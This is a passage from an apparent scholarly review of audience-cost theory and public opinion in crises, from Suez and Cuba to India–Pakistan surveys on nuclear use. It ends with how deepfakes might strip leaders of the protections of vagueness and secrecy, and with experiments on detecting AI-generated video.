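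Egypt refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and a small force landed at the canal's northern end. The Soviet Union threatened missile attacks on London and Paris, and the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars while the pound was already in trouble. Britain and France accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and began to withdraw, leaving Egypt in possession of the canal. This is one of the clearest cases of democratic leaders making an explicit threat and failing to enforce it.

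British opinion polls from the period show how voters reacted:

| 1956 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| August | What to do if negotiations failed | 33% military action, 47% economic and political action |
| September | Whether to threaten Egypt with an occupation of the canal | 34% approved, 49% disapproved |
| 1–2 November | Whether military action was right | 37% right, 44% wrong |
| 10–11 November | Whether Eden had handled the situation well | 53% agreed |
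| December | Whether military action had been right | 49% right, 36% wrong |
| December | Whether accepting the ceasefire was right | 53% right, 34% wanted to continue |

Suez closely matches Snyder and Borghard's ideal test because more people had opposed an ultimatum than supported one. The public did not punish Eden for backing down. The opposition Labour Party attacked him for using force and called it illegal, and critics accused him of lying about the arrangement with Israel. The 15 Conservatives who abstained in a confidence vote had wanted a harder line from the beginning. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, although some hawkish colleagues may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election. Mollet's approval rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March. He could tell French hawks that Britain had made him stop.

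The polls do not show what Eden's approval would have been if he had never issued the ultimatum, which is the comparison Tomz's experiment was designed to make. American pressure also gave him an unusually good excuse for backing down. The figures are therefore consistent with an audience cost of a few points, but hard to reconcile with one of 24 points, the size Trager and Vavreck measured for a specific threat.

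Eden's accountability to voters may even have weakened his threat. According to Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal, Nasser saw film of a large anti-war rally in London's Trafalgar Square and cancelled his plan to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla.

### Why leaders seldom pay

Eden's ultimatum was exceptional because most leaders avoid saying exactly what they will do. Snyder and Borghard draw on Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences", and those who issued clear ultimatums had nearly always decided to fight already. Leaders make threats partly to find out how determined the other side is, and a leader who commits before finding out may end up in a war that neither side wanted.

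A vague threat also leaves room to explain a retreat. The leader can say that the warning did not cover the opponent's action, that a boycott fulfilled the threat, or that the real response will come later. The report that prompted the threat may also turn out to be false. In a rare historical example, the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after it realised that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighter aircraft there.

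Snyder and Borghard argue that when people punish leaders for weakness, the punishment rarely depends on a broken promise. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter's administration initially rejected force, and in December 76% of Americans approved of his handling of the crisis. By January, 58% thought he should have acted more strongly. In early April, 77% said it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum within the first 72 hours. Carter did not publicly raise the prospect of military action to free the hostages until 17 April. A rescue mission failed a week later, he took no further military action, and by June 74% rated his handling of the crisis negatively.

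Most of this looks like an inaction cost, since the public had turned against Carter before he made the threat. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaint that his actions didn't match his threats, although they acknowledge that pollsters never asked precisely that. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that someone who is publicly challenged to a game of chicken and declines has already played. A leader therefore cannot avoid an inaction cost by staying quiet.

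Snyder and Borghard also dispute the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's account of the 1962 war, in which Nehru stirred up public anger against China and then could not retreat because of it. Nehru decided to push Indian troops forward into disputed territory in late 1960, when public interest in the border had died down. Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was an aggressor and expected to beat it. The only assessment of the military balance they had heard was their government's, which was badly wrong. In Fearon's terms, their false belief that India would win had made war look better, and the penalty for retreat may have mattered much less.

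Opponents often misunderstand the domestic politics that are supposed to make a threat credible. During the Tibetan rebellion of 1959, Mao Zedong took criticism in the Indian press as evidence that the Indian government supported the rebels, according to research on Chinese leadership meetings that Snyder and Borghard cite. A leader who makes that mistake might treat an angry post or a forged clip from the other country as official policy.

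The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). All of them involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and ended without war. He too found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. He argued that the theory holds only if the adversary understands that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down. In a reply, Slantchev lists among Trachtenberg's claims that opponents ignore commitments even when democratic leaders make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

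Slantchev answers that audience-cost theory does not specify which kinds of government can generate the costs, so evidence about democracies does not refute it. Another difficulty with Trachtenberg's argument is that leaders who work so hard to avoid a clear commitment presumably believe that breaking one would hurt them. Audience costs may therefore be real, even though this caution shows that they are a poor tool for coercion.

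### Whether democracies' threats succeed more often

If audience costs make threats believable, threats by leaders who answer to voters might be expected to succeed more often. Several statistical studies seemed to confirm this. Many of them used a list of militarised disputes since 1816 and counted a threat as effective if the target did not respond with military action. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) found that this list contains few threats of any kind and few successful ones by democracies. Some of the disputes are incidents such as a patrol seizing a fishing boat, in which nobody demanded anything. The measure of success was also flawed, because it did not distinguish a target that ignored a threat from one that gave in.

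Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser repeated the test with a list that Sechser had compiled for the purpose. It covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded, under threat of force, that another change its behaviour, and records whether the target complied. Threats by democracies succeeded no more often than threats by other states.

This is strong evidence against a general democratic advantage, but it does not show that audience costs are zero. Democracies' threats may be more credible and still fail as often as anyone else's if democracies demand more. Snyder and Borghard point out that the United States told the Taliban to hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda in 2001 and told Saddam Hussein to give up power in 2003. Neither complied, but that was hardly because they thought the United States was bluffing.

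### The Cuban missile crisis

In the Cuban missile crisis the authoritarian side backed down, as Fearon's theory would predict. On 4 September 1962, after Republican senator Kenneth Keating publicised rumours of Soviet missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles there, but he did not say what he would do. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that the White House issued the warning because of domestic politics, not because it expected the Soviets to do anything so reckless.

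The Soviet Union had already decided to put missiles in Cuba when Kennedy publicly warned against it in September 1962. On 16 October, he told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the missiles did not matter, because doing nothing after the warning would increase the risks. This is one of the clearest records of a president worrying about his own threat, though it is uncertain whether he had voters or the Soviets in mind. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the wording of the warning left room for a limited response. "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" he asked, and suggested that surveillance, a naval blockade and a warning never to launch the missiles might be enough.

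Kennedy told the country about the missiles on 22 October. He demanded that the Soviet Union remove them and announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba as a first step, again without committing himself to a second. The next day, he and his brother Robert, the attorney general, agreed that Congress would have impeached the president if he had done nothing. They feared an inaction cost, since 70% of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba even before the missiles were revealed, although most did not want a war.

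In the public part of the settlement, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He kept this secret mainly so that allies would not think he had traded away their protection, but it also meant that American voters judged the settlement without knowing about this concession. Kennedy's approval rose from 60% before the crisis to 76% immediately afterwards, then fell back to 66% by March 1963, partly because Soviet troops were still in Cuba.

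Nobody knows how much an open missile trade would have hurt President Kennedy politically. On 27 October Robert Kennedy worried that an ordinary person would consider the Soviet offer reasonable and would not understand why the United States had rejected it and bombed Cuba. The brothers feared looking too aggressive as well as too weak, so secrecy gave them more freedom but may not have saved the president from a large political penalty.

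The secrecy also shifted some of the humiliation to Moscow. The Soviet public and the rest of the world saw missiles leaving Cuba but not the American concession made in return. British newspapers soon reported that Khrushchev was facing criticism at home for the withdrawal, although his colleagues had many other reasons for removing him two years later. Secrecy can protect one leader but hurt the other, who may need a visible concession to justify stopping.

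Khrushchev seems to have given little thought to Kennedy's domestic position. He sent missiles to Cuba even though his foreign minister warned him that they would cause a political explosion in the United States. He expected Kennedy to keep any discovery quiet until after the congressional elections in November. When he publicly demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey, it did not occur to his advisers that publicity would make the trade harder for the White House. American public pressure was real, but it did not deter Khrushchev from deploying the missiles in Cuba, and there is little evidence that it persuaded him to withdraw them.

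In an earlier nuclear crisis, public opposition to a threat encouraged the president to compromise rather than stand firm. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower said that the United States would use tactical atomic weapons to defend islands held by Taiwan. He faced a belligerence cost when the threat caused an outcry at home and abroad, and he responded by sending an envoy to suggest that Taiwan withdraw its troops from the islands.

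### Costs that leaders avoid

The main objection to all this historical work is the selection effect, which the political scientist Kenneth Schultz has pressed hardest. The bias could be large. Suppose that 50 leaders would lose 5 points of approval for a failed bluff and another 50 would lose 30. If 20 of the first 50 bluff and fail, but only 2 of the others do, a historian will find 22 failed bluffs with an average penalty of

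(20 × 5 + 2 × 30) ÷ 22 = 7.3 points

The true average for all 100 leaders is 17.5. By this reasoning, Eden may have issued his ultimatum partly because he had little to lose.

Snyder and Borghard have two answers. First, a threat can signal resolve through audience costs only if the leader risks incurring them, so some leaders should incur them, and some do. Second, historians can look for fear of punishment in private records, even when the punishment never came. The second answer is better because the expectation of punishment does leave evidence. Schultz himself had recommended this kind of research. Records from the Cuban missile crisis show real fear of voters, but mostly of how they would react if the president failed to act.

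Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, used statistics to address the selection effect. They modeled how leaders choose between threatening, standing firm and backing down, then estimated the audience costs that best explain the choices in the historical data. This method gives an estimate even for leaders who avoided the penalty. They found that leaders of many kinds face audience costs, and that democratic leaders face larger ones. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* used a related approach to estimate the costs for 125 countries, and found that a free press and a history of rivalry also affect their size.

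These results make it hard to argue that audience costs do not exist. But the costs are inferred from behaviour in the statistical models, so the estimates may include anything that makes retreat unattractive after a threat, such as hawkish voters or a leader's concern for allies. The results therefore cannot show whether the public cares about broken promises in particular, which is what Snyder and Borghard dispute.

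The selection effect may be weaker in South Asia. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) argue that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, the kind most likely to lead to war, and that their leaders can therefore choose carefully which crises to make threats in. India is an exception because it has disputed Kashmir with Pakistan since 1947, and its prime minister cannot choose when gunmen will attack there. Leaders who cannot avoid a crisis have to manage audience costs during it, mainly by choosing their words carefully.

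Selection is also a problem in research on nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that scholars on both sides of the debate over whether such threats work have neglected how states select themselves into these confrontations. That is a good reason not to treat the outcome in Cuba as typical.

### Autocracies and vague threats

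Comparisons between democracies and autocracies also mislead if autocrats can face audience costs. Weeks separated autocracies in which powerful insiders can remove the leader from those in which one person controls the security services and appointments. She estimated that a threat had about a 27% chance of meeting a military response if it came from a democracy or a single-party state, 37% if it came from a military regime, and 48% if it came from a personal dictatorship. The estimate for military regimes was not clearly different from that for democracies. She used the measure of success that Downes and Sechser criticised, so these figures may exaggerate how well threats worked, but her main point, that insiders can punish an autocrat, does not depend on them. In Pakistan, where generals overthrew elected prime ministers in 1977 and 1999, a civilian leader has to consider how both the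 army and voters would view a retreat.

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested public reactions in China. Their respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, so an authoritarian government can face something like an audience cost. But they approved of bluster (vague threats that the government did not carry out). They were also more forgiving of restraint when the government presented it as preparation for future success.

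This supports the historians' account of why leaders are vague. Leaders also have a positive reason to make vague threats, because these can earn approval even when no action follows.

### Public attitudes and nuclear credibility

A recent survey experiment on the credibility of nuclear threats challenges the view that opponents pay little attention to public opinion. In *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, Sukin and Seitz (2026) report that public opinion shaped how people interpreted nuclear signals, especially those from democracies. People also gave weight to the leader's psychology and ideology. Sukin and Seitz conclude that observers may discount a powerful arsenal if the public does not support the threat to use it.

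Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence among people closer to government. Their study, *Atomic Responsiveness*, was an experiment with British parliamentarians and with government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made participants more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country, and made other countries' nuclear threats more credible to them. Public opinion had a weaker effect on their views about retaliating for a nuclear attack.

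Both experiments suggest that Snyder and Borghard underestimate how much outsiders can learn from domestic politics. But the experiments concern whether the public supports a policy, not whether it would punish a leader for breaking a promise. In that respect, they fit Snyder and Borghard's argument, and the case of Nasser watching the Trafalgar Square rally, better than Fearon's argument.

Snyder and Borghard's claim that leaders avoid clear commitments therefore holds up well, as does their claim that a public can punish weakness without any broken promise. Their claim that opponents fail to notice domestic pressure applies to Khrushchev but is too broad. Their view that voters care little about inconsistency needs the most qualification, because people in survey experiments in many countries punish inconsistency when they see it. Outside a survey they may not see it, since Potter and Baum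 found in 35 years of military disputes that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only where both widespread media and a strong opposition exist. Audience costs in real crises are probably small most of the time because leaders are careful about what the public hears, and the costs could be larger if that care failed.

### Whether false content can remove the protection

If vagueness and secrecy keep audience costs low, the question about fabricated content is whether it can take either protection away.

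A vague threat protects a leader because it doesn't specify what would trigger action or what the action would be. Fabricated content can supply either detail. If a prime minister has warned of "consequences" for a serious attack, a fake video of burning barracks may convince the public that such an attack has happened, and a forged recording may turn the warning into a promise of air strikes, though the prime minister can deny making that promise. Leaders who say little in public, as Narendra Modi and Imran Khan did on Twitter in 2019, make fewer real promises that the public can hold them to, but saying little does not protect them from an inaction cost if people believe an invented attack.

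The Keating episode shows how an unconfirmed report can weaken this protection. Rumours about missiles created political pressure that helped produce a public warning Kennedy later regretted. The rumours were broadly right about Soviet intentions, but the pressure would have been much the same if they had been wrong. Kennedy still kept the wording loose enough to choose a blockade over an air strike. The Nicaraguan case is more reassuring because the Reagan administration found the mistake and dropped the threat, but it did not face millions of people who believed they had seen the aircraft arrive.

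Secrecy is vulnerable in a different way, because a forgery that is partly right is harder to deny than one that is entirely wrong. If a forged document had appeared on 27 October 1962 describing an American offer to give up missiles in Turkey and Italy, Kennedy could truthfully have denied the Italian part, but a full account of the talks would have exposed the concession he was trying to hide. A leader might abandon a secret bargain to avoid having to explain it. But a government can also benefit from the liar's dividend by dismissing a genuine leak as a forgery.

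## Survey experiments on crises between India and Pakistan

Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,566 people in India and 1,039 in Pakistan that spring, and ThePrint reports that 54% of the Indians and 43% of the Pakistanis named the other country as the greatest threat to their own. These answers do not show what people would want their leader to do in a crisis. Indians in the seven-country replication rated a leader lower for staying out of a war, but that war was unrelated to Pakistan. Since 2021, a few researchers have asked people in both countries about a crisis between the two, and one was running a survey in Delhi when a real crisis began.

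### A Pakistani leader who has made no threat

*Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia* (2021), by Christopher Clary, Sameer Lalwani and Niloufer Siddiqui, reports a survey experiment with 1,823 people in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Unlike leaders in most audience-cost experiments, the leader in this one had made no threat and had to respond to a provocation by the other side. Respondents gave more support to a leader who escalated than to one who de-escalated. Siddiqui said at a 2022 discussion of the Stimson Center's survey report *Confidence and Nationalism in Modi's India* (2022) that Pakistanis preferred escalation even when it led to the deaths of Pakistani soldiers.

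This is the most direct experimental evidence of an inaction cost in either country, and it suggests that the cost depends on who is in charge. Respondents were more likely to support escalation when a military leader ordered it than when a civilian did. Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui did not find that military leaders also got more support for de-escalating, even though few people would doubt a general's patriotism. If generals gain more support than civilians for striking but not for holding back, they have a stronger political reason to strike.

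Leaders who de-escalated could win more support by stressing the dangers of conflict, but they still ended up with less than if they had escalated. Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui call the remaining gap an opportunity cost, because it is approval the leader could have gained. Suppose a prime minister with 50% approval would stay at 50% by showing restraint but rise to 60% by striking. An ordinary opinion poll would show no penalty for restraint. But a leader who badly needs those 10 points may feel as much pressure to strike as one who stands to lose them, while a secure leader can more easily do without them.

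### Tweets and press releases

How a leader talks about a crisis may also affect what people want. Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister from 2018 to 2022, used his personal Twitter account 96 times in 218 weeks to declare Pakistan's resolve against India. In a computer analysis of 125 of his Twitter threads and press releases about India, words that carried positive or negative feeling made up 7.36% of the words in his tweets and 6.2% of those in his press releases. Most of the difference came from words with a negative tone (4.75% against 3.25%), and hardly any from words that name an emotion, such as "hate".

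In a writing exercise in the summer of 2020, serving Pakistani national security officials all responded to the same invented crisis with India, so their tweets could not have been about more upsetting events than their press releases, as Khan's may have been. The officials had run official or semi-official social media accounts and helped to draft real press releases. They wrote a press statement for the prime minister's office and a thread for the prime minister's own account, 26 messages in all, and three research assistants independently compared the statements with the threads. In the tweets, officials more often called the dead soldiers "jawans" (young men) and justified retaliation in terms of national honour. In the press releases, they more often appealed to international law and due process.

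These messages were the model for a summer 2022 experiment with 1,687 Pakistani adults who used social media. All respondents read that India had announced strikes on Pakistan and that the Pakistani government had confirmed the deaths of five soldiers and five civilians, including women and children. They then read a message from a prime minister from their preferred party. The message was randomly assigned to be either escalatory or de-escalatory, and to be either a tweet or a press release.

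The table shows the effect of reading an escalatory message instead of a de-escalatory one. Answers are on a scale from −1 to +1. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Press release | Tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Support for retaliatory strikes | +0.08 (0.04) | +0.22 (0.04) |
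| Correct memory of the number of casualties | +0.067 (0.044) | −0.096 (0.038) |
| Willingness to consider security officials' doubts | +0.07 (0.059) | −0.093 (0.06) |
| Willingness to join a street protest | about 0 | +0.104 (0.06) |
| Support for anti-India organisations | −0.08 (0.05) | about 0 |

If everyone had either fully supported strikes (+1) or fully opposed them (−1), an effect of 0.22 would mean that 11 people in every 100 had changed sides. An effect of 0.08 would mean four in 100. The gap between the tweet and the press release is 0.14, and its standard error is roughly

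√(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057

The gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.25.

Most of the other effects are weaker. The increase in willingness to protest and both results on security officials' doubts could be due to chance. An escalatory tweet did make people worse at remembering how many had died. Respondents also found the tweets more aggressive than the press releases, by 0.08, but were slightly less likely to expect war after reading them, by 0.039. The difference in expectations of war is about the size of its standard error, so it is little evidence that tweets make people underestimate the danger of escalation.

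The experiment also cannot show whether the medium or the wording caused the difference, because every tweet used emotional language and every press release used official prose. Separating the two would have required some respondents to read a tweet in official prose and others a press release in emotional language.

In *Cheap Tweets?*, Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024) focused on the medium. They surveyed foreign policy experts in the United States, India and Singapore, as well as members of the American public, and found that people generally considered a threat equally credible whether it came in a tweet or a press release. MIT News reports that a slight majority of those who read a tweet later identified it as a White House press release, which may help explain this finding. People who don't notice the medium are unlikely to react to it, so the wording probably accounts for most of the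 effect in the Pakistani experiment.

The two results can also both be right because the studies asked different questions. Harris and Lin-Greenberg tested whether outside observers believe a threat, while the Pakistani respondents said what they wanted their own government to do. An emotional message might therefore increase the demand for war at home, moving the leader closer to what Fearon calls lock-in, without convincing the rival that the leader is any more determined.

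That remains a conjecture, because none of the Pakistani respondents saw the prime minister break a promise. They showed more support for strikes, but the experiment did not test whether they would have punished a leader who failed to order any. They were also unusual in using Twitter. By one estimate fewer than 5% of Pakistanis have an account, though in a national telephone survey about 17% said they used the site. But leaders' posts reach many other people through television and newspapers, and Khan's online call for a nationwide "Kashmir Hour" in 2019 brought demonstrators onto the streets.

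### Support for using nuclear weapons

In February and March 2023, Gallup Pakistan interviewed 2,000 Pakistani adults at home, and the Indian polling firm CVoter interviewed 4,155 Indian adults by telephone. Both firms used the same hypothetical scenario with the countries reversed. In the Pakistani version, India attacked a Pakistani base in Kashmir, Pakistan's army fought back, and India then bombed a military base in rural Punjab. In the Indian version, Pakistan was the attacker and the bombed base was in rural Gujarat.

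Some respondents read that the enemy had used a conventional bomb, and others that it had used a "low-yield, tactical nuclear bomb" that killed the same number of people. Low-yield usually means an explosive force of up to 10 kilotons, compared with 15 for the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Respondents then chose how their own country should reply.

Pakistanis who could choose among three kinds of weapon answered as follows:

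| India's attack | Conventional reply | Low-yield nuclear reply | High-yield nuclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 51% | 38% | 12% |
| Low-yield nuclear | 24% | 45% | 31% |

About half of the Pakistani respondents were willing to use nuclear weapons first, and three-quarters would have used them in reply to a nuclear attack. Whether Pakistan had used a conventional or a nuclear bomb, about 40% of Indian respondents chose a low-yield nuclear reply and between 28% and 32% chose a high-yield one. A clear majority of Indians would therefore have used nuclear weapons first, contrary to India's official policy. When the only choice was between a conventional bomb and a low-yield nuclear one, 59% of Indians and 61% of Pakistanis chose the nuclear bomb.

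The story made that choice seem to have few drawbacks. Respondents read that a low-yield nuclear reply would kill no more people than a conventional one, and they did not have to face the enemy's response. Lalwani made a similar point about the Stimson Center survey, in which 68% of Indians wanted their country to have more nuclear weapons than its enemies. He compared the question to asking people whether they would like a bigger house than their neighbour's without mentioning the price.

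Some respondents also saw the smaller nuclear bomb as a form of restraint, because they thought it would hit soldiers and spare civilians. Even among respondents who said they were not trying to calm the conflict, 47% of Indians and 32% of Pakistanis gave reasons that involved restraint.

Results from other surveys are more mixed. In a 2016 survey experiment by Benjamin Valentino and Scott Sagan, just over half of Indians were willing to use nuclear weapons against a terrorist group based in Pakistan. Soon after the 2019 crisis, a majority of Pakistanis told Gallup that they opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with India. People may find it easier to reject nuclear first use in principle than to reject a small nuclear bomb when it is listed as a possible response.

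One group read descriptions of what each weapon does to people and their surroundings, including the fireball and radiation from a nuclear explosion. Among Indians whose scenario began with a conventional attack, the descriptions increased support for a conventional response by about 5 percentage points and reduced support for a high-yield nuclear response by about the same amount. The descriptions had no such overall effect in Pakistan.

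The descriptions had more effect on people who felt very warmly towards their compatriots and very coldly towards people in the rival country. This group made up 53% of the Indian sample and 42% of the Pakistani one. Without the descriptions, its members were 10 percentage points more likely than other Indians, and 11 points more likely than other Pakistanis, to choose the high-yield weapon. With the descriptions, that difference disappeared in both countries, although support for a low-yield nuclear response did not fall. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that even very hostile people can moderate the most extreme demands when they learn what those demands involve.

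The main results include only respondents who correctly recalled which kind of bomb the enemy had used. Indians were nearly 20% less accurate when Pakistan used a nuclear bomb in the story, whereas Pakistanis were more than 45% more accurate when India used one. Many Pakistanis seem to have assumed that an Indian attack would be nuclear, even after reading that it was not. The Pakistanis who correctly remembered a conventional attack may therefore be an unusual group, which makes the contrast between the two rows of the table less certain. The main findings were similar when the analysis included all respondents.

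That mistake is also relevant to false claims of escalation. If many Pakistanis already expect India to use nuclear weapons, they may be less likely to doubt a false report that it has done so than Indians would be to doubt the same report about Pakistan. A wrong survey answer is only weak evidence of that expectation, since respondents who were not paying full attention to the story may have guessed.

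### Delhi before and after the Pahalgam attack

All these experiments used invented crises, but Charaniya (2025), in *War and Peace*, measured the effect of a real one. Interviewers were going door to door in Delhi in April 2025 when gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Charaniya then had them interview more people in the city, which gave 495 responses from before the attack and 618 from after it. The table shows how far average answers moved on a five-point scale, adjusted for differences between the two groups.

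| Change after the attack | Pakistan | Bangladesh | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a peaceful settlement | −1.21 | −0.60 | −0.54 |
| Support for military action | +0.94 | +0.33 | +0.18 |
| Support for a compromise | −1.16 | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| Trust in the country | −1.03 | −0.20 | −0.55 |

A shift of about one point is very large on a scale that spans only four points. Before the attack, people in Delhi had been the most dovish in the four places Charaniya surveyed, so the shift did not start from an already hawkish position.

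Good news had much less influence. In the Delhi sample, hearing about India's peaceful 2015 settlement of its border with Bangladesh increased support for a peaceful settlement with Pakistan by 0.25 points, about a fifth of the drop that followed the attack.

Indian officials blamed Pakistan for the attack, but respondents also became more hostile to Bangladesh and China. Correcting false content about an attack may therefore not remove the hostility it caused, because people who have become more suspicious of every neighbour may not return to their earlier views when they learn that one was innocent.

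Charaniya could not plan for the attack and so could not preregister this part of the study. The people interviewed before and after it were also different, and all came from a handful of neighbourhoods in one city. More importantly, the second group had also heard that India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share, and expelled Pakistani diplomats, and that Modi had promised to punish the terrorists and "their backers". The figures combine the effects of the attack and of what leaders said and did about it, so they cannot show whether Modi was following opinion in Delhi or leading it.

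### Whether the public pushes leaders or follows them

For a Stimson Center survey, CVoter telephoned 7,052 Indians in April and May 2022, and 90% said that India would probably or definitely defeat Pakistan in a war. Clary, Lalwani, Siddiqui and Neelanjan Sircar, who designed the survey, warned that leaders might struggle to back down if the public thinks a war is winnable. But 71% of respondents supported Modi, and Lalwani suggested at a Stimson Center discussion that a leader this popular could either stand firm or back down without much political damage.

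Sircar's example was the border crisis between India and China that began in 2020. In a poll that August, 59% of Indians said their country should go to war with China. The government instead negotiated a de-escalation in February 2021, and throughout the crisis only about 15% of the public was critical of its policy. Sircar thought it may have helped that Indians found it hard to work out what was happening on the border, and he wondered whether governments might deliberately spread confusion to relieve the pressure on themselves.

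*Does interstate conflict affect attitudes towards domestic minorities?* (Clary, Lalwani and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment in the same 2022 survey to study how a foreign crisis affects opinion about Muslims in India. Respondents read that India accused Pakistani or Chinese forces of killing 20 Indian soldiers. In some versions, Modi ordered a counterattack in which 10 enemy soldiers and five more Indians died. In others, he took no immediate action but promised a "befitting reply" at a time and place of India's choosing.

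The article's appendix shows that the counterattack did not make respondents more confident that Modi would protect Hindus from Muslim extremists, or ordinary people from criminals. Siddiqui said at the Stimson discussion that support for Modi's actions held up whether or not he escalated. The researchers suggest that Indians already regarded Modi as a hawk, so another tough act could add little to his reputation.

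This is good evidence that Modi can delay a response, but weaker evidence that he can let an attack go unanswered. A promise of a befitting reply is still a threat, though a vague one, and respondents did not find out whether he kept it. Indians also do not automatically approve of his policy. Governance Now's *Few Indians approve of the way Modi is tackling Pakistan* (2016) reports a Pew survey of 2,464 Indians from that spring, several months before an attack at Uri killed 18 soldiers.

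Leaders in Pakistan also get more support from their own partisans, and the experiment with tweets suggests that they can influence what those partisans want. The experiment compared escalatory messages with de-escalatory ones, so part of the 0.22 effect may have come from calming messages that reduced support for strikes. A prime minister who can raise the demand for retaliation may be able to lower it too. It is still unclear how far this applies in India, where *Public Opinion and Rising India* lists the public's response to media and political cues among the questions for future research.

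The record of actual crises also suggests that leaders have considerable freedom. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in February 2026 that Indian and Pakistani leaders had been rather adept at containing escalation after the initial violence. Another Carnegie Endowment paper found no public evidence that, in any of the crises it examined, Pakistan had begun taking the steps that would make a threat of nuclear use credible. Leaders who did what their publics chose in the 2023 survey would have behaved very differently.

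The armed forces do not seem to have lost much public support by stopping either. In an Indian survey reported by The Quint, the share of people with a lot of trust in the forces was 91.1% before the May 2025 ceasefire and 92.3% after it. Geo News' *97% of Pakistanis hail army's performance during recent clashes with India* (2025) gives the results of a Gallup Pakistan survey from the week after the ceasefire, in which 96% of respondents thought that their army had won. People easily forgive an army for stopping when they believe it has won, so these figures are weak evidence of how either public would have treated a leader who stopped after an obvious defeat.

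Both publics therefore seem to push hardest for some response to an attack, and to leave a trusted leader more room to decide its size and timing. A false claim of escalation would be most dangerous if it persuaded people that an attack had gone unanswered, and less dangerous if it only reported another atrocity after the leader had already retaliated.

None of these studies used fabricated content either. In the experiment with tweets, India announced the strikes and Pakistan confirmed them. In the 2022 Indian survey, only India claimed that the other side had attacked, but no group heard a denial from the other side. The people Charaniya interviewed were reacting to a real massacre. If a third of the public believed a false report, and it raised their support for military action against Pakistan as much as the Pahalgam attack raised support in Delhi, average support would rise by about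 0.3 points instead of 0.94.

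## Experiments on deepfakes, corrections and false denials

The pressure a false report puts on a leader depends partly on how many people believe it. Since about 2020, researchers have measured belief by showing people real and fabricated media and asking what they think is genuine, but they have rarely used footage of a war.

### Telling real video from synthetic video

Early experiments suggested that political deepfakes were less deceptive than many people feared. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) found that a deepfake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2021) found that people considered deepfake videos of a politician about as credible as false text or false audio. If anything, audio was slightly more convincing than video. Both studies predate generators that can produce a realistic scene from a written description.

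*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 Americans in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with three newer generators, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and judged whether each clip was real or AI-generated. They were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They mistook 38% of the AI videos for real ones and 37% of the real videos for AI.

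Mistaking real videos for AI could be the more common error in a crisis. Suppose that one clip in five is AI-generated and that people judge as accurately as they did in this test. Out of 1,000 clips, they would correctly label 123 as AI-generated but also mislabel 292 real ones, so about 70% of the clips they called AI-generated would be real.

Some kinds of AI video are harder to spot than others. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants identified as AI-generated 79% of the clips that animated a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description and 49% of those in which AI had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame. A forger could use this last technique to add a second burning building to a real video of one. However, the experiment used a different generator and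 only six clips for each method, so the differences may not hold for other videos.

People could be more or less accurate in a crisis than in these tests. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may never ask whether a video is real. But a feed supplies sound, captions and other users' comments, which can reveal a fake. Neither test covered recycled footage, where a viewer can correctly judge an old clip of shelling to be real but still be wrong about which war it shows.

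People who cannot spot a fake often don't realise it. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the least accurate quarter of participants judged 45% of the videos correctly but were 62% certain of their answers on average. Overconfident participants were more willing to share videos they thought were real and less willing to share those they thought were AI-generated. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many people who spread a fake crisis video may be sure it is genuine.

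### Whether video persuades more than text

Experts tend to expect video to do the most harm. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts gave deepfake video an average threat rating of 6.19, compared with 5.57 for text. Barari, Lucas and Munger's results did not support that view, but a later experiment with 2,085 people did. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

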